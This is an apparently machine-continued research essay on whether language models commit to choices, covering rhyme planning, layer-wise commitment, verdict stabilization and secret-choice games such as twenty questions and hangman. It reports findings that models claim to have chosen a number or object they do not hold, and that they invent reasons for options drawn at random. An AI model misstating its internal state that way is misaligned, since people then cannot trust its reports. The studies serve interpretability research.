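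Research on human memory suggests another possible sign of commitment. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Goschke and Kuhl (1993) that people recognise intentions they have yet to carry out more readily than completed ones. A settling state might similarly stay active until the model had written the target, then fade. That pattern would be weak evidence by itself, because a mere forecast of "rabbit" would also stop being useful once the model had written the word.

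A tester could also ask the model whether it meant to write a particular word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic injected known concepts into models' internal states and found that some models could, in certain situations, notice and identify them. The models could also, to some extent, recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they had received. The tester could replace the last word of a finished line with "habit" and ask the model whether it had meant to write that. If the model said no, even though "habit" had been active at the line break, this would suggest it treated the two candidates differently. But the model might only be judging which word suits the line better, so the tester should again use lines that suit both.

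## Testing whether a choice stays fixed

A model that chose "rabbit" at the line break could still drop the word two tokens later. The last condition on the checklist, stability, requires that a choice survive minor changes to the text but be dropped when it no longer makes sense.

Researchers have studied whether a model's choices last over periods from the computation of a single token to an entire conversation. A choice can last for different reasons over different periods, so a model that keeps its choices over one period might not keep them over another.

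### While the model computes one token

A word can become a model's top candidate partway through its layers, and later layers could still replace it. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, argues that they don't. He uses *prolepsis* for a pattern in which early layers fix the outcome, attention heads carry it to the output, and no later layer reverses it, even if the outcome is wrong.

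Jacopin studied two small models, Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). "Early" here refers to the lower layers, not to an earlier position in the text. In the rhyme experiments, steering worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. A July 2026 revision adds that changing the line break has no effect in these models, which is similar to what Ma and Rui found for most of theirs. Jacopin's results therefore concern how a model picks its next word rather than how it plans a line.

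To test whether a choice could be reversed, Jacopin gave Gemma an unfinished poem whose third line ended in "about". He suppressed the features for words that rhyme with it and injected "around" from layer 22 upwards, which gave "around" a probability of 46%. He then also injected "back" at layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose to 51%, while "back" never got much above 0.001%. An attention head in layer 21, which Jacopin considers the main route for the decision, didn't respond to "back". He concludes that the commitment is irrevocable.

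The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The head in layer 21 runs before layer 23, so it couldn't have responded to a change there. Jacopin also injected "around" at every layer from 22 to 25, so "back" had to compete with the injected "around" rather than with a choice that Gemma was maintaining by itself. And he didn't try "back" at those three layers without "around". If it has little effect there anyway, we can't infer anything about commitment from its failure. The test also used only one prompt and one pair of words.

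Jacopin's other evidence comes from factual recall in Llama. He took 89 pairs of prompts about different subjects, such as two car makers, and replaced the states at the subject's name in one prompt with those from the other, four layers at a time. Replacing the states in the lowest four layers changed the model's answer in 22.5% of 596 trials, while replacing those in the top four never changed it. He infers that the model's decision is irrevocable by layer 12.

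But we'd expect the same result if the information had moved. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at "fright" stopped working once the line break had its own copy of the rhyme. In Llama, attention may already have carried the information needed for the answer from the subject's name to the end of the prompt by layer 12. If so, changing the name's state after that would leave the copied information intact. A tester would have to alter the state at the end of the prompt to find out whether the answer can still change.

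Some evidence also goes against the general claim. Researchers can convert the state after each layer into word probabilities to see which word would be most likely if the computation stopped there. When Jacopin did this for rhymes, suitable words appeared in Llama's layers 11 to 14 but were gone by the last layer. He describes this as searching without committing, and suggests that committing may take more than 16 layers. But if the most likely word at an early layer counts as a commitment only if it remains so at the last layer, then by definition no layer can reverse a commitment.

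Each layer adds its adjustments to the numbers it receives instead of starting again, so a strong preference persists unless a later layer cancels it. A favourite may therefore survive without any special mechanism for keeping a choice, and Jacopin acknowledges that this could explain his results.

Failing to correct a choice is therefore different from resisting reconsideration. Bratman's notion of stability applies to agents who could reopen a question but generally don't, whereas Llama's later layers may have no way to reopen it. The text is also fixed while the model computes a token, so no new reason to change the choice can appear. At most, the model can fail to use a reason that was already in the prompt. A tester could look for this with prompts such as "In this story, the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome. Visitors can see it in". If "Paris" leads in the middle layers and "Rome" leads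 at the end, the later layers can correct an early favourite.

### Over a written answer

When a model works through a problem in writing before it gives a verdict, its preference can change along the way. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured when this preference stops changing in answers that end with "yes" or "no".

Before each token, they calculate how likely the model would be to continue with the final line "Verdict: yes" and how likely it would be to continue with "Verdict: no". They don't let the model write either line. They multiply together the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in each one, and then take the difference between the logarithms:

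δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

If δ is zero, the two verdicts are equally likely. If it is positive, "yes" is ahead, and its share of the probability that the two verdicts have between them is

1 / (1 + exp(−δ)).

A δ of 2 gives "yes" a share of 88%, and a δ of −2 gives "no" the same share. When several wordings express the same answer, Zhang and colleagues first add up the probabilities of those wordings.

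The preference has *stabilized* at the earliest token before the verdict where the model favors the answer it eventually gives, |δ| is at least 2, and the other answer never moves ahead afterward. The *lead* is the number of tokens from there to the verdict.

Suppose the question is whether 3 + 4 + 6 + 5 is even. The model has to add the first two numbers, add the last two, give the total, say whether it is even or odd, and then give a verdict.

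| What the model has written so far (invented values) | δ | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 | 93% |
| The first sum, 7 | −1.1 | 25% |
| The second sum, 11 | −2.4 | 8% |
| The total, 18 | 1.2 | 77% |
| "parity =" | 3.0 | 95% |
| "parity = even" | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| "Verdict:" | 7.5 | 99.9% |

The model then writes "yes". Its preference stabilizes at "parity =", where δ is above 2 and "yes" keeps the lead until the answer. The first δ value is also above 2 and favours the right answer, but "no" takes the lead afterwards. "Yes" regains the lead after the total and keeps it, but δ is still below 2 at that point.

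Nobody could have known at "parity =" that the lead wouldn't change again. Someone who saw only the first three rows might have concluded that the model had settled on "no", since its share had reached 92%. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that counted the answer as settled once δ was at least 2 away from zero and the same answer had led for three tokens in a row. On questions about even and odd numbers, that answer matched the model's eventual answer only about 52% of the time, no better than chance. Rules tuned on other answers to the same task were correct 90% to 100% of the time, but they gave a result only once the model was some way through its answer, and each was tested on at most 29 cases.

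The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which always wrote its most likely token. The results were as follows.

| Task | Tokens before the verdict | Average lead | Average lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

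Two other Qwen models and one GLM model gave similar results. When Zhang and colleagues reran the test with tighter control over the answer format, the leads shrank considerably. They warn against treating any particular number of tokens as a property of the model.

Any lead that exists must be at least one token long, because the definition considers only tokens before the verdict. The researchers emphasize that the lead was positive in every task, but its length is more informative. That length has to be interpreted in light of the template. In the main version of the even-number task, the model has to write "even" or "odd" on the line above its verdict. A reader would know the answer at that point, but the researchers' software counts it as given only when "yes" or "no" appears. A lead of three or four tokens is about the distance from "even" or "odd" to "yes" or "no".

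In the comparison task, the preference stabilized on average 31 tokens before the verdict, which came after only 37 tokens, so the model usually favoured its final answer almost from the start, before it had written out the sums. Perhaps it could estimate which sum was larger, whereas a rough estimate wouldn't show whether a total is even. The model was right only 84% of the time, and the preference also stabilized early in eight of its ten wrong answers, so the measure tracks what the model is going to write, whether or not it is true.

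It is less clear what the preference does. Zhang and colleagues steered the model to change δ, but the strongest setting moved it by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical distance from zero of about 2.6. None of the model's verdicts changed. They don't claim that the text after stabilization is irrelevant to the answer. A tester could check whether it matters by changing the total from 18 to 19 after the preference for "yes" has stabilized. If the verdict becomes "no", the model was still relying on what it had written, and its preference had remained stable only because nothing had disturbed it.

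For the same reason, a preference that has stopped changing isn't necessarily stable. Every answer has some last point at which the leading option changes, even if it changes at random, and the preference will look fixed after that. To show that a choice is stable, a tester has to give it an opportunity to change.

### Secret choices in a conversation

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the first role will readily say that it has thought of something. Researchers have used games like this to test whether models can keep a choice that doesn't appear in the conversation.

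In Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, the model says it has thought of a number from 1 to 10, and the researchers ask whether it is one particular number. They repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, in separate conversations. If the model has a number in mind and answers honestly, its rates of saying "yes" must add up to 1:

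P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models tested. These models said they had thought of a number, then answered "no" for almost every possible number. The other six had sums between 0.2 and 1.2, and the models that did answer "yes" tended to do so for 7.

A sum close to 1 is only weak evidence that the model has stored a number, although a sum far from 1 is good evidence that it hasn't. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, but this was probably a coincidence, because it scored 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. A better sign would be a "yes" rate near 100% for one number and near zero for the rest, because every conversation has the same text up to the question and hence the same internal state. GPT-4o's "yes" rate was instead about 60% for 7, 20% for 6 and 12.5% for 8.

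In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked two models up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They counted how many answers each model gave before its answers together ruled out every object on a list of 60. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

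Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a stored object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, length and so on, it still finished only 27.5% of its games. Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects, so the number game is better evidence about stored choices.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps a secret choice by asking for it directly. The model had to choose one of ten numbered options and answer another model's questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked which option it had selected, but only in a copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't affect later turns. GPT-4o's answer differed from the previous turn's 43% of the time when the options were numbers, and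 23% of the time when they were things such as animals. For every model tested, nearly every conversation included at least one change. GPT-4o's answers in the main conversation never contradicted one another, though, so the other model's questions wouldn't have revealed the changes.

Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal goal. They trained a smaller Qwen model to give the same answer throughout a conversation when asked for its secret choice. The rate at which its stated choice changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every conversation, and there was no sign that a secret choice was guiding its answers.

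Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, questions whether the model had made a choice that could drift. When someone asks "Which option did you choose?", the question becomes part of the text and the model computes a new state before it answers, so the answer shows which option the model favours at that point. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for cases where researchers mistake such an answer for evidence of an earlier choice.

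Shkolnikov compared two versions of the game in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one, he told the model to secretly choose one of ten options and reply "DONE". In the other, he also told it, "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." Both versions then used the same five questions and scripted answers, and he asked the model for its secret choice at several points during the game.

| | Asked to choose secretly | Told which choice was secret |
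|---|---|---|
| Later answers about the choice | Spread across the ten options | About 99.9% of the probability on the stated option |
| Changes between turns | Similar to those that Luo and colleagues found | Almost none |

In a third version, the program drew an option at random from the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model then stuck to that option in about 99% of cases. When asked, it also gave reasons for the choice, although the option had been drawn at random. So these models can keep to a choice over several turns, as long as the choice appears in the conversation.

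This is a persuasive reinterpretation of the drift, but it doesn't show that the models can hold a choice internally. In the versions where the choice stayed fixed, the model could use attention to retrieve it from the text each time, as a player could by looking at a note. Shkolnikov argues that we can't discover a model's internal representation of a target by asking afterwards, but he doesn't deny that a model can have one.

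### What would count as a stored choice

A person playing twenty questions could think of a spoon in one game and a tiger in the next, even if both games began with the same words. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model working only from the visible conversation can't do this reliably.

Suppose a player in a game of hangman has uncovered "_ a _ e" and now guesses the letter K. The model has to fill in the K if the secret word is "cake", and reply that there isn't one if the word is "wave". The visible text is the same in both cases, so the model will have the same probabilities for its reply and can't be sure of giving the right one in both. Drawing the reply at random doesn't help, because the draw isn't connected to the secret word.

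Baldelli and colleagues' proof rules out such a model having a secret that differs between games with identical text. Their broader conclusion, that it can't both keep its secret open and answer consistently, goes slightly too far. A model could do both by working out a favourite word, such as "cake", from the opening, storing it in its state there, and using it throughout the game. It would then pick the same word whenever a game began with the same text. Shkolnikov's results make this unlikely for his two models, because a stored word should have received most of the probability when he asked about it, but the probability was spread across different answers.

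If a model's choice can differ between games with identical visible text, something outside that text must record it. In hangman, a model that reasons before replying could choose a secret word in its hidden reasoning, but according to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning after each turn. They document failures at the game in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When they gave models a private notepad that carried over between turns, the models became consistent. To test consistency, they split a game into several copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that still fitted, using a different word each time. A model passes only if it confirms the word it reveals and rejects all the others.

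They used the same test in a game where the model plays a patient for a medical student to diagnose. If no fixed illness determines the model's answers, a student could ask sensible questions, get plausible replies and still learn the wrong lesson.

Passing the test shows that a model's answers agree with one another. To show that an internal state is responsible, a tester would need to change that state. For example, the tester could find two openings that list the same ten numbers in different orders, where the model usually reports 84 after the first and 21 after the second. They could then replace the state at "DONE" in the second game with the one from the first, and ask separate copies of the model which number it chose, whether the number is even and whether the number is more than 50.

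| Question | Second game, unaltered | If the state stores the choice of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Which number did you choose? | 21 | 84 |
| Is it even? | No | Yes |
| Is it more than 50? | No | Yes |

If all three answers switch, the state at "DONE" contains a choice that the model uses. If only the first switches, the state may just make the model more likely to output "84". If none switch, the model may compute its answers from the list when the question arrives, though the choice could also be stored at another position.

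### A distraction, then a good reason

None of these experiments tests both whether a choice survives distraction and whether it changes when the model is given a good reason to choose again. Shkolnikov tested only the first, and a written choice survived his five mildly distracting questions.

Suppose an AI travel assistant has to book one of two hotels, the Alba or the Mercer, which suit the traveller equally well. It writes that it will book the Alba. In some conversations, the tester then adds that the Mercer has repainted its lobby. In others, the tester adds that the Alba has closed. In a third set, the tester mentions the repainted lobby before the assistant has made any choice, to show which hotel it would pick without an earlier one.

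| Assistant (invented numbers) | Books the Alba after the lobby news, with no earlier choice | Books the Alba after choosing it and hearing the lobby news | Books the Alba after choosing it and hearing that it has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a stable choice | 50% | 95% | 2% |
| Chooses afresh each time | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Never changes | 50% | 98% | 97% |

The first column is necessary because an assistant can end up with the same hotel without having committed to it. If the Alba were clearly better, an assistant that chose afresh at every step would also book it in 95% of conversations. When the two hotels are equally good, only the earlier choice can explain why the assistant stays with the Alba.

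The assistant that never changes its choice does best on the distraction and would look the most committed if the tester stopped there. But it still tries to book the Alba after the hotel has closed. It is more extreme than even Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent, which stops once it believes it has succeeded. People make choices in advance so that they can rely on them later, and this choice is no longer any use to the traveller. The assistant might simply be repeating a name from earlier in the conversation. Language models are good at copying text, so when the model has written its choice down, giving it a good reason to change is a more demanding test than distracting it.

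Most reasons to switch are weaker than a hotel being closed, so the tester should also try reasons of different strengths. Suppose both hotels cost €100, and the tester raises the Alba's price a little more in each new conversation. Without an earlier choice, the assistant starts to prefer the Mercer when the Alba costs €103. If it has already chosen the Alba, it doesn't switch until the price reaches €120. The €17 difference measures how strongly the assistant keeps to its earlier choice. The difference would be zero if the assistant chose afresh, and unlimited if it never switched.

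If the traveller mentions the Mercer's lobby, the assistant might reasonably take this as a hint that they would prefer the Mercer, so the tester could put both pieces of news in a search result instead. The tester should also include conversations in which the Mercer closes, since an assistant that has chosen the Alba shouldn't switch to a closed hotel just because the news is important.

A choice that exists only in a model's internal states is harder to test. For the couplet, the tester could insert a note, such as "This poem will appear on blue paper", between the line break after "grab it" and the second line, without changing the state at the line break. If the second line still ended in "rabbit", the choice might have stayed fixed. But the model might also have chosen the same word again after the note, because the carrot is still in the first line.

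To separate these explanations, the tester could start with a choice the model wouldn't normally make. They could steer it towards "habit" at the line break, just strongly enough that the line usually ends in "habit" without a note, and then add the note about the paper. If the line goes back to ending in "rabbit", the model has probably chosen again. If it still ends in "habit", the early choice has persisted despite the distraction, and a note with an instruction to end the line with an animal should then bring back "rabbit".
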